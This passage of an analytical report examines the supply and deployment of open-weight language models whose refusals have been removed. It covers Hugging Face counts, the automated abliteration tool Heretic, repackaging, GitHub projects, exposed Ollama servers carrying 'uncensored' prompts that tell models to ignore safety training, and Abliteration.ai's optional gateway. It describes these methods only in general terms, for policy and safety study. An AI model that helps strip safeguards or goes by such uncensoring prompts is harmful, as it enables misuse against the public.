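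The tutorials and the models also lead readers to each other. Labonne both writes about modified models and publishes them, and mlabonne's model card for *Qwen3-0.6B-abliterated* refers readers to an article for more about the technique. The card describes the model as part of a research project on how refusals work. The tutorial, in turn, links to finished models.

### From one original to several copies

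10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and reviewed everything 15 prolific accounts had published. GPT-5 sorted the resulting 17,727 candidates and rejected about 30 percent as irrelevant. The rest, which date from January 2024 to early March 2026, include 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 repackaged copies. These totals are approximate, because no human checked the sorting and 10a Labs didn't measure how many models the search missed.

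Repackagers usually make a model small enough for an ordinary computer by storing each of its weights less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The 4-bit version fits in the memory of many laptops, though its answers may be slightly worse. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj found that the most common size of modified model was 8.1 billion parameters. More than half of the models he identified used a file format designed for consumer hardware.

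Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but one account's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. The other originals average fewer than two.

Most people who modify models do not also repackage them. Only 24 percent of the accounts that published originals also made compressed copies. The originals came from many different accounts, and 61 percent of those accounts published just one model, which may reflect people following a tutorial once.

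Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 percent of the copies. The busiest, which describes itself as a team, made 2,905 copies and has a public request system with roughly 3,000 discussions. Another chose models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring. The third is run by a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, so modified ones are a sideline. The student, and perhaps others, will repackage almost any popular model as a service, so repackaging a modified one needn't express any view about refusals.

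10a Labs concludes that taking down an original achieves little because copies remain in other accounts and on other hubs. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* likewise found that 33 percent of the models it had identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. 10a Labs's conclusion is convincing for models that several people have copied, but an average of 2.4 copies doesn't mean that every original has a copy. Removing an obscure model that nobody has repackaged may well make it hard to find.

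Repackaging is concentrated in a few accounts, and 10a Labs argues that changes there would affect more of the supply than similar changes among the makers. This has been partly tested, because the account that chose models by keyword has disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs writes that further copies of these survive elsewhere, but does not say how many.

Repackagers also seem fairly easy to replace. Sokhansanj describes one who made many popular compressed models and has since become less active, yet the supply kept growing. Much of the work is automated, so another account could take it over. A hub that acted against the largest repackagers would probably cause some temporary disruption, and would also inconvenience people who use those accounts for ordinary models.

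Companies take part in this exchange too. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned the hobbyist who created Dolphin to modify a model by the French company Mistral for its service. Community accounts then published 73 repackaged copies of the modified model for free, according to 10a Labs.

### Which models people modify

The supply of modified models depends on what the large developers release. Sokhansanj found that the number of new modified models tended to jump after major open-weight releases and suggests that some groups have a routine for adapting each new model.

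In early 2024, Chinese models accounted for 1 percent of the new repositories in 10a Labs' data. (A repository is the folder in which a hub stores a model and its documentation.) By the second quarter of 2025 their share was 55 percent, and it has since stayed between 43 and 51 percent. Most of the change comes from Alibaba's Qwen models. 10a Labs attributes the change to Qwen's wide availability, not to a preference for Chinese models among people who remove refusals.

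Microsoft's Phi models, by contrast, fell from 3.5 percent of the repositories Sokhansanj studied before March 2025 to 1.4 percent afterwards, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safety training may be harder to remove because of how Microsoft trained the models to reason. That would be encouraging for developers, but the figures don't rule out a simpler explanation, that fewer people wanted to use Phi.

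### Heretic and the rise in output

Heretic, which automates abliteration, came out in late 2025. Its developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, described it as "fully automatic". On 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *В Индии найден мертвым создатель инструмента для снятия ограничений с моделей ИИ* (2026) reported his death.

People published about 89 original modified models a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before Heretic's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's output. The number of accounts that had published an original rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

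Heretic's users also tend to publish more than one model. About 49 percent published only one, compared with 69 to 75 percent of people who used fine-tuning. Heretic's users published an average of 4.6 models each, and one account used the tool on 72 model families in 79 days.

Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for about 54 percent of new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout the four and a half months, people made about 183 models a month with Heretic and about 155 a month by other or unidentified methods. Those 155 are still well above the earlier total of 89 a month. On this estimate, Heretic accounts for roughly three-quarters of the increase.

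Heretic's true contribution could be larger or smaller. About a fifth of all originals had descriptions that did not show how they were modified, and some of these may have come from Heretic, but some of its users would have modified a model anyway by an older method. The average of 89 could also hide a rise that had already begun, although Sokhansanj saw growth slowing in the summer of 2025, apparently because developers were releasing fewer notable new models. Still, the change in November was so fast that Heretic probably played more than a small part in it.

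A larger supply of modified models needn't mean more use. Some of the new models are probably near-duplicates that hardly anyone runs, and 10a Labs found that software projects built on modified models began to multiply in mid-2025, months before Heretic came out.

### When a tool replaces the tutorial

In a 2024 tutorial, Labonne already offered code that readers could run unchanged, and directed those less interested in the technical details to a ready-made library. 10a Labs therefore exaggerates somewhat when it writes that removing refusals required a working knowledge of a model's internals before November 2025. Still, people following the tutorial had to work through a series of steps and saw Labonne's warnings along the way, while someone who uses an automatic tool may never see a tutorial.

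In Labonne's case, this loses only two short sentences about danger. The steps may have mattered more than those sentences, because readers had to look at the model's answers to harmful requests and saw at least a little of what it would now do. Someone who modifies 72 families of models in 79 days is unlikely to read many of their answers.

More would be lost if tools replaced a course like the Masterclass, because people could then produce a modified model without hearing of a gate.

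But a tool could deliver a warning more reliably than a tutorial does. Its developers could make it test each finished model on harmful requests, show the user the results, and add them to the model card with a note on what was changed. Users could delete this information, but many people leave default settings alone, and it would then reach people who download the model as well as the person who made it. A tutorial's author can't attach a warning to the models that readers make, and has no control over what a translator cuts.

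Heretic's maintainers therefore have unusual influence. A change to its default model card could affect about half of all new modified models, whereas a change to Labonne's tutorial would not affect any of its copies. The maintainers may not want to add a warning, though, since the tool's description equates safety training with censorship.

Tutorials still attract readers. Labonne's article gained about 24 upvotes a month between April 2025 and September 2026, a period that includes Heretic's first ten months. People may now read it to understand a technique that they use software to carry out.

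Users of hosted services don't even need a tool. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) reports that Abliteration AI's models help security teams but also create new risks of misuse. Wright's *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (2026) reports that the company launched the cheaper version in October 2026, the same week that researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites. Wright called it "the worst possible time" because criminals were looking for ways to exploit the flaws before website owners could fix them.

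A customer of such a service doesn't have to modify, download or run a model, so tutorials and model cards could have even less influence. But a company has customers, accounts and a reputation, so it is better placed than an anonymous uploader to notice and stop misuse.

### Why the published totals differ

Three studies of modified models on Hugging Face give totals between 8,608 and 12,360. They searched at different times, used different search methods and counted different things.

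| Study | Total | Period | How the researchers searched | What the total includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 11,598 | Published August 2025 | Started with 1,218 known examples and followed links between models and training data | Any model judged to lack safeguards, including some that never had any |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 8,608 | Up to 9 September 2025 | Keywords in names, tags and model cards, including "roleplay" | Repositories of text-generating models, including repackaged copies |
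| 10a Labs | 12,360 | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Keywords in several languages and a search of 15 prolific accounts, sorted by GPT-5 | 3,471 originals, 8,164 copies, 547 merged models and 178 harmful datasets |

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* uses relationships between models to look for those that lack safeguards, because many model cards don't mention refusals. For example, if a card lists a training dataset known to contain harmful material, the model probably lacks safeguards even if its name is innocuous. The researchers mapped such links among 17,104 models and used a program to spread the labels from the known examples to the rest.

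They then checked a random sample of 84 models that the program had labelled uncensored, and confirmed that all 84 were. By the calculation used earlier for the Masterclass's gate, the program could still have wrongly labelled up to about 3.5 percent of the models it counted as uncensored, or roughly 400. The check doesn't measure how many uncensored models the program missed.

The total of 11,598 is a poor measure of how often people remove safety training, because the study counts any model without adequate safeguards, including base models that had no safety training to remove. The most downloaded model on its list, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the study itself describes as having no moderation mechanisms. That model is the ordinary starting point for a large number of harmless products, so its download count is less alarming than it would be for a model that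 somebody had stripped of its refusals.

Sokhansanj's keyword search has the opposite weakness of missing models with unremarkable names, though it too can count some that nobody meant to uncensor. He excluded other kinds of software, such as image generators, but kept ambiguous cases. When 10a Labs sorted its own search results by purpose, about 30 percent were irrelevant. If the same were true of Sokhansanj's repositories, his total would fall to about 6,000. The two searches used different terms, so this only indicates how much sorting can change the total.

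The monthly rate within a single study, such as the rise from 89 to 338, is better evidence of growth than the difference between the two studies' totals. Subtracting 8,608 from 12,360 does not show that people published 3,752 modified models in six months, because Sokhansanj's data include models from 2023, while 10a Labs started with January 2024 and searched in more languages.

10a Labs' count of 3,471 original modified models is the best available measure of how often people have removed safety training and published the result. Its total of 12,182, which also includes copies and merged models, is more relevant to how many places someone could download a modified model from. Both figures are small compared with Hugging Face as a whole, which had more than 2 million models when Sokhansanj collected his data. By his count, modified models made up about 0.4 percent of the site.

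### What downloads and upvotes can't show

Sokhansanj's 43.1 million downloads sound like a vast audience. But he points out that a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Downloads are also even more concentrated than repackaging, with five accounts responsible for 60.6 percent of them. (The article's abstract attributes this share to the top 5 percent of accounts, which would be about 65, but its detailed results refer to five.)

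Hugging Face's download counter can overstate or understate how many people use a model, and the site doesn't publish how many different people download each one. A programmer whose system fetches a fresh copy every night adds 365 downloads a year without anyone else using the model. The counter records only one download if a company downloads a model once and offers it to 10,000 customers. Sokhansanj had no download figures for 837 repositories, and his count leaves out other hubs.

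He reasonably thought at the time that hosted services were a minor gap, because in October 2025 he found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for access to AI models. Companies now sell access to modified models directly, so download counts probably miss more of the use than they did then.

It is also unclear which versions people prefer. 10a Labs describes compression as what makes a model practical to use, and the number of compressed copies supports this. Yet Sokhansanj found uncompressed models were the most downloaded. Both could be true if repackagers and researchers repeatedly download the large originals while hobbyists each download a small copy once. Sokhansanj also had to infer compression from the models' descriptions, so he may have labelled some compressed models as uncompressed.

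Upvotes are even harder to interpret. Someone may upvote Labonne's article because they followed every step, because the explanation is clear, or to find the page again later. The reader who compared it with cracking games listed "fun" as an interest, which could describe someone who modified several models or someone who only enjoyed reading the article. Someone who uses the method for fraud has no particular reason to upvote the article.

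10a Labs classifies some originals by technique, and one of its categories involves the same research library that Labonne's code uses. This doesn't show that their makers had read the article, because several tutorials and notebooks were in circulation and Labonne had adapted the code from somebody else's. Researchers could survey the people who publish modified models to find out how many started with a tutorial, which one they used and whether they remember any warning in it.

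## What happens to safety norms among people who deploy models?

A safety norm is a shared expectation about what a responsible person does, such as testing a model before customers use it. Researchers can count the software people build on modified models and the servers they leave open to strangers, but they can only infer from those counts whether anyone's standards have changed. No published study appears to have followed a group of deployers over time to find out.

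### Projects built on modified models

10a Labs searched GitHub for software that uses modified models. It started with 44,705 candidates and kept 1,643 projects that run on a modified model, recommend one or use one by default. General chatbots make up 37 percent of these projects, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs make up 16 percent each. The rest include erotic roleplay and coding tools.

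Most of these projects have a small following. The full set has about 11,600 stars, an average of seven per project. The 109 projects that use models from one prolific account have 4,264 of those stars, and the rest average fewer than five. These low counts suggest that many are personal experiments, though a company could use a program without starring it. Some projects do reach other people. For example, 110 mention a connection to the messaging app Telegram, where someone can chat with a modified model without installing anything or seeing its model card.

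Thirty percent of the projects use Hartford's Dolphin models. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama, which offers Dolphin in its own library, so a developer can add it with a single command. The descriptions of 43 percent of the projects mention Ollama, while only 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

Developers created about 30 such projects a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, before Heretic automated the removal of refusals, so Heretic can't have started it. 10a Labs concludes that use depends more on how easily people can install a model than on how many models exist.

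That is plausible, but 10a Labs doesn't compare these projects with AI software in general. AI coding tools made programs much easier to write in 2025, and projects built on ordinary models may have multiplied just as fast. If so, the growth would be weak evidence of attitudes to refusals.

Developers of document-processing programs, such as those that sort invoices, have little reason to care whether a model refuses requests. A few may have met a refusal while summarising a police report. Others may have picked Dolphin because it was on the list. 10a Labs calls the lack of safety constraints in the less obviously harmful projects "a deliberate design choice", but choosing a convenient model doesn't prove that the developer wanted those constraints gone. Some developers may not have thought about refusals, which also reflects their norms but is different from deciding that refusals are bad.

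### Are a quarter of the projects malicious?

10a Labs classed 411 projects (25 percent) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 (75 percent) as ambiguous. It had no category for harmless projects, so a novelist's writing assistant would count as ambiguous. The ambiguous label therefore doesn't mean that a project is suspicious.

The malicious category covers projects designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, and those whose content "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". A penetration tester's tool is also designed for hacking, and the quoted phrase could describe legal erotic fiction. The dataset contains 257 cybersecurity tools, 9 malware generators and 92 erotic roleplay or storytelling projects, which total 358 if each project has only one type. At least 53 of the 411 malicious projects must therefore be something else, perhaps chatbots with alarming descriptions.

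Some projects are clearly malicious. One GitHub user maintains a "master hacker" assistant and a malware generator, both running on a version of Dolphin. The user didn't need to alter the model, because the instructions, tools and interface around it made it malicious. The Masterclass advises deployers to control models through this same layer of software, which can also direct a model towards crime.

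The 25 percent figure is best read as the share of public projects that an AI model classified as malicious. The model sorted the projects once, and no human checked the results. The figure could as easily be too low as too high, because criminals have little reason to publish their code or describe it honestly. It also doesn't measure harm, which would require knowing who ran the software and what they did with it.

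*Consiglieres in the Shadow* found only 229 such projects on GitHub in 2025, mostly for chat. The difference from 1,643 reflects different searches as well as growth. It also identified 52 web services that used models without safeguards, and found that at least 25.5 percent of the open models behind such services were used in breach of their licences. This is clearer evidence about norms than the malicious label, because a licence states what its writer expects. But without the same figure for services running ordinary models, it doesn't show that people who deploy modified models are more careless about licences than others.

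### Do deployers add outside controls?

The Masterclass tells students never to deploy a modified model without a tested gate. Nobody appears to have counted how many deployers follow such a rule. 10a Labs recorded what the 1,643 projects were for, but not whether they checked the model's actions or answers. The projects' code is public, so another team could examine it for these checks.

The closest evidence concerns a much simpler precaution, keeping strangers from using a model. Ollama, which runs models on the owner's machine and passes their answers to other programs, has no built-in login. A normal installation accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but the owner can open it to a network, and some common installation methods do so automatically. If that network is the public internet, anyone who finds the server can use the model.

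For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the internet for such servers daily for a year, with a few gaps. They found 152,137 addresses. The number open on a given day rose from 10,473 in February 2025 to 16,059 a year later. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, which could mean a brief test or a quickly fixed mistake, but a tenth appeared on at least 90 days.

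Xu and colleagues also checked whether owners installed security fixes. For each of five known flaws, they identified the servers running a version without the fix and rechecked them at the end of the study. Depending on the flaw, between 0.43 and 2.90 percent had been upgraded and between 30 and 65 percent had disappeared, which leaves at least 32 percent still running an old version.

This looks like neglect, though the scan may exaggerate it. If someone replaces an old server with a new one at a different address, the scan records a disappearance, not an upgrade. New servers tend to run newer software, and the share of servers without the fix for one flaw fell from 55 to 24 percent in seven months, mostly because old servers disappeared and newer ones appeared. Some of the oldest servers could also be decoys that security researchers run to attract attackers.

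SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 open Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. At least 201 of them, about one in 870, had a standard set of "uncensored" instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training. These owners had changed the model's instructions but may not have changed its weights. The scan could detect only instructions that the servers revealed, so the true number is higher.

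Neither scan counts modified models, and none of the ten most common models that Xu and colleagues list has a name suggesting that someone removed its refusals. The scans also can't show what share of deployers are careless, because they don't include servers behind a login or a firewall. They do show that many thousands of people who run their own models have skipped a basic control. People who run modified models are probably not much more careful, but that is a guess.

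Companies do no better, according to the security firm Intruder. It reports in The Hacker News (2026) that it scanned about a million exposed services and found AI systems more vulnerable and misconfigured than any other software it had investigated. Intruder sells protection against such problems. It also says it found its targets by looking for web addresses with names like "ai" or "llm", so the results may not be typical of the rest of the internet.

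An open server is a greater risk when the model's refusals have been removed. Suppose a firm builds a good gate into its customer-service program but leaves the model's server open. A stranger can skip the program and send requests straight to the model. An ordinary model might still refuse some of them, but a modified one would answer most. The gate would pass every test in the Masterclass's final project, but it would protect the firm only from people who use the program.

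### Defaults and available filters

The software's default settings seem to matter as well as carelessness. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) found 320,102 public services running 15 kinds of AI software and sent requests without a password to a sample of each kind. About 80 percent of the sampled Ollama servers responded. For Open WebUI, Jan and vLLM, the figure was below 3 percent.

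The nearly thirtyfold difference between Ollama and vLLM is more likely due to login requirements than to how careful their users are. Ollama doesn't ask for a login, and some of the other tools do. Hou and colleagues point out that a low figure can also mean the public part of a service is only a web page, with the model somewhere else, so better protection doesn't explain all of the difference. Still, most people seem to keep whatever security their software came with, so safeguards that deployers have to build from scratch are likely to be rare.

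Deployers who want to add a filter may also struggle to find a suitable one. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety called the Columbia Convening, reports that developers often can't find safety classifiers with the behaviour, speed and performance they need. Some of the filters it compares for open models work only in English. A small firm serving customers in Polish might want a filter and reasonably conclude that none of these would do the job. Counting firms without filters would therefore overstate how many don't care about safety.

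### Abliteration.ai's optional gate

Abliteration.ai, a start-up in Palo Alto, sells the combination the Masterclass argues for, a model that rarely refuses and a gate to control it. In September 2026 it launched a modified version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that can build working exploits. SC Media quotes co-founder Devon as saying the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by modelling what attackers do.

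A company spokesperson told Gizmodo, for *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company therefore accepts that some refusals belong in the product whatever the customer's rules are, and it needs a reason for drawing the line there and not at, say, nerve agents.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it alarming that US companies are selling "access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation". Gizmodo notes that the federal government's voluntary safety checks for new models exempt open-source ones.

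The gate is optional, and every gate feature requires a separate paid plan, according to the company's documentation, *Policy Gateway*. Using a modified model without a gate is therefore cheaper, although the Masterclass rules it out.

Paying customers get a more thorough gateway than the one in the Masterclass's final project. It checks the model's answers as well as the requests, and it can let a message through, block it, rewrite it, replace the answer with a short summary or send it to a human. It can also remove personal details. The customer writes the rules, which can match listed words or use OpenAI's moderation categories, such as harassment and hate.

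The word lists are an odd choice for this market. The Masterclass criticizes refusal as just keyword matching, which describes model refusals poorly but does fit a rule that blocks any message containing a listed term. A security team that bans the word "ransomware" will block its own reports about ransomware, while an attacker can avoid the block by using other words. However, the gateway can identify which of the customer's projects sent a request, so a hospital could set different rules for its doctors and receptionists, a distinction that a model's refusals can't make.

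Customers can run a policy in a mode that records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. This is a sensible way to try out a new rule, but a firm could leave the policy in that mode for years and truthfully tell an auditor that it had a policy gateway. Customers can also enforce a policy on only a percentage of requests, so two identical messages may get different results. Enforcement then lacks the consistency that the Masterclass presents as one of a gate's main advantages over a model.

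The gateway can also relax a policy automatically. If it refuses or escalates too many requests, it can switch to recording only for a set time. This would limit the damage if a badly written rule blocked half of a company's customers. But a burst of refusals may also mean that someone is attacking the system, and then the gateway would stop blocking requests during the attack. An ordinary model behind the gateway would still refuse some of them itself.

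There appear to be no published figures on how many Abliteration.ai customers buy the gateway, or how many of those buyers let it block anything. The company presumably has both numbers. They would be better evidence of what deployers consider necessary than anything now available, because these customers have been offered the gateway and only have to pay for it.

### Insecure code from tutorials and forums

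None of this shows that teaching materials make deployers careless. The best evidence on cause comes from studies of what happens when people copy insecure examples in ordinary programming.

*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, by Felix Fischer and colleagues, measured how often insecure code from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, appears in Android apps. The researchers collected 4,019 pieces of security-related code from the site. Reviewers judged 1,360 of them by hand, and a program trained on those judgements classified the rest. The researchers then looked for close matches in 1.3 million apps. They found security-related code from the site in 15.4 percent of the apps, and 97.9 percent of those, or roughly 197,000 apps, contained at least one insecure piece.

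The scale of the matching makes it very likely that bad examples spread widely, although a match doesn't prove that an app's developer copied the code from Stack Overflow. The developer and the Stack Overflow post could both have taken it from an older source. Only 1,161 of the 4,019 pieces of code were insecure, but almost every app with a match contained at least one of them, so good advice on the same site evidently didn't stop insecure code from spreading.

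For *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, Tommi Unruh and colleagues instead started with a handful of highly ranked tutorials that had known flaws and searched 64,415 web projects for code with the same structure, even if a programmer had renamed the variables. They found 117 similar vulnerabilities and confirmed by hand that eight of them came from one tutorial. This effect is much smaller, partly because they looked for only a few examples. They call the link "substantial, if not causal", which fits the eight cases but is too strong for the other 109.

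A 2016 experiment gives stronger evidence. Yasemin Acar and colleagues gave 54 Android developers the same programming tasks but different sources of help. Developers who could use only Stack Overflow wrote significantly less secure code than those who could use only the official documentation or only books, though they produced more working code than the documentation group. Because the researchers assigned the sources, careless programmers' preference for Stack Overflow can't explain the difference. People under time pressure use whatever code gets the program running, and they pick up its faults.

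The open Ollama servers may be an example of the same thing among people who deploy models. Xu and colleagues write that tutorials routinely tell users to open the program to other devices. This helps someone who wants to reach a desktop model from a laptop at home, but is dangerous on a rented server with a public address. They cite Ollama's help page for this claim, not a count of tutorials, so it is unknown how many open servers were set up by following a tutorial.

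For refusal removal, these studies are relevant to habits that readers may pick up from Labonne's tutorial, such as checking only whether the model answers, and much less relevant to whether the tutorial makes anyone want a model without refusals.

### Leaving safety to someone else

Suppose a clinic's chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. A large company trained the model, a hobbyist removed its refusals, someone else compressed it, Ollama listed it, a programmer built a chatbot on it, and the clinic installed the chatbot. Each can plausibly think that safety was somebody else's job. The hobbyist may agree with Hartford that the user is responsible, and the programmer may assume that a model in a public library has passed some kind of check.

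In a 2023 study, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects about guidelines for responsible AI. The engineers often felt that the questions in the guidelines were beyond their power or outside their job. They worked on one component of a larger system and tended to leave the ethical questions to whoever came before or after them in the supply chain.

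Widder, Nafus and colleagues had earlier studied an open-source project for making deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body. Its contributors drew on the open-source principle that people may run software for any purpose. They also tended to believe that technology is neutral and that deepfakes were inevitable. These beliefs limited what they thought they were responsible for. Weidmann's description of models as "tools" and Hartford's heading about inevitability closely resemble these beliefs, although neither man took part in the study.

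Interviews can't show whether contributors believed technology was neutral before they joined the project. Some may have joined because they already believed it, and others may have adopted the idea later to justify work they enjoyed. The engineers in the 2023 study weren't, as a group, working on modified models, so passing responsibility along seems to be common in AI, not just among people who remove refusals. Modifying a model adds people to the chain of responsibility and removes a safeguard that worked even when everyone in the chain assumed somebody else was in charge.

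Outsiders also have difficulty holding anyone to account. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the type of network for nearly a fifth of the open servers it found, and many of the others were on home connections, where no cloud company can shut them down. The company argues that accountability is now spread across thousands of households, while a few large developers still supply nearly all the models.

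The Masterclass counters this tendency by telling deployers that they are responsible for the gate and requiring them to write down what it might miss. An engineer who would have downloaded Dolphin anyway may well finish the course more careful. Teaching people to remove refusals could therefore improve some deployers' norms while increasing the number of deployers.

### Do tutorials create demand or follow it?

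A good deal of evidence supports the view that tutorials have little effect because they only serve readers who already want the refusals gone. Hartford's post, for example, answered questions that people kept asking him. According to Gizmodo, many customers complained in June 2026 that Anthropic's Fable 5 was refusing harmless questions about biology and cybersecurity. Abliteration.ai seems to be selling to developers with that complaint. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes underground forums where experienced users guide newcomers looking for a criminal tool.

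A tutorial that responds to existing demand can still matter, because many people give up on what they want when it turns out to be difficult, and clear instructions reduce the number who do. Easy installation also keeps people from giving up, but without teaching them anything. The three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
| --- | --- |
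| Tutorials shape practice | Projects repeat a popular tutorial's choices and omissions, and new projects change after somebody corrects it |
| Tutorials follow demand | Complaints about refusals rise before tutorials and projects do, and withdrawing a tutorial changes little |
| Easy installation drives use | Projects multiply when a model becomes easier to install, and most use whichever model is easiest |

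The application data fit the third explanation best. It predicts Dolphin's large share, the many references to Ollama, and growth that began before Heretic. Demand for a model without refusals doesn't easily explain the document-processing programs, but it probably explains many of the cybersecurity tools, whose developers had good reason to expect refusals.

Nobody appears to have tested the first explanation on modified models. Researchers could look for a tutorial's distinctive mistakes in the 1,643 projects, as Unruh and colleagues did with web code. They could also compare the months before and after a translation appeared in a particular language, but so much else changes at the same time that the result would be hard to trust.

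The explanations may also apply to different decisions. Someone who removes a model's refusals usually wants them gone, and is unlikely to have got the idea from a tutorial. But they probably have no strong feelings about logins, security updates or testing the finished model, and will follow the instructions or default settings. If so, withdrawing Labonne's tutorial would hardly reduce the number of modified models, but adding a safety test to it, or a login to Ollama, could change how people deploy them.

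An experiment like Acar's could check this. Researchers would ask developers to build a small service on an open-weight model, giving half of them an ordinary tutorial and the other half the same tutorial with a section on access controls and testing. They would then examine what each group built, and whether the second group kept up the precautions in a later project without instructions. If it did, the tutorial would have changed a norm and not just one piece of software.
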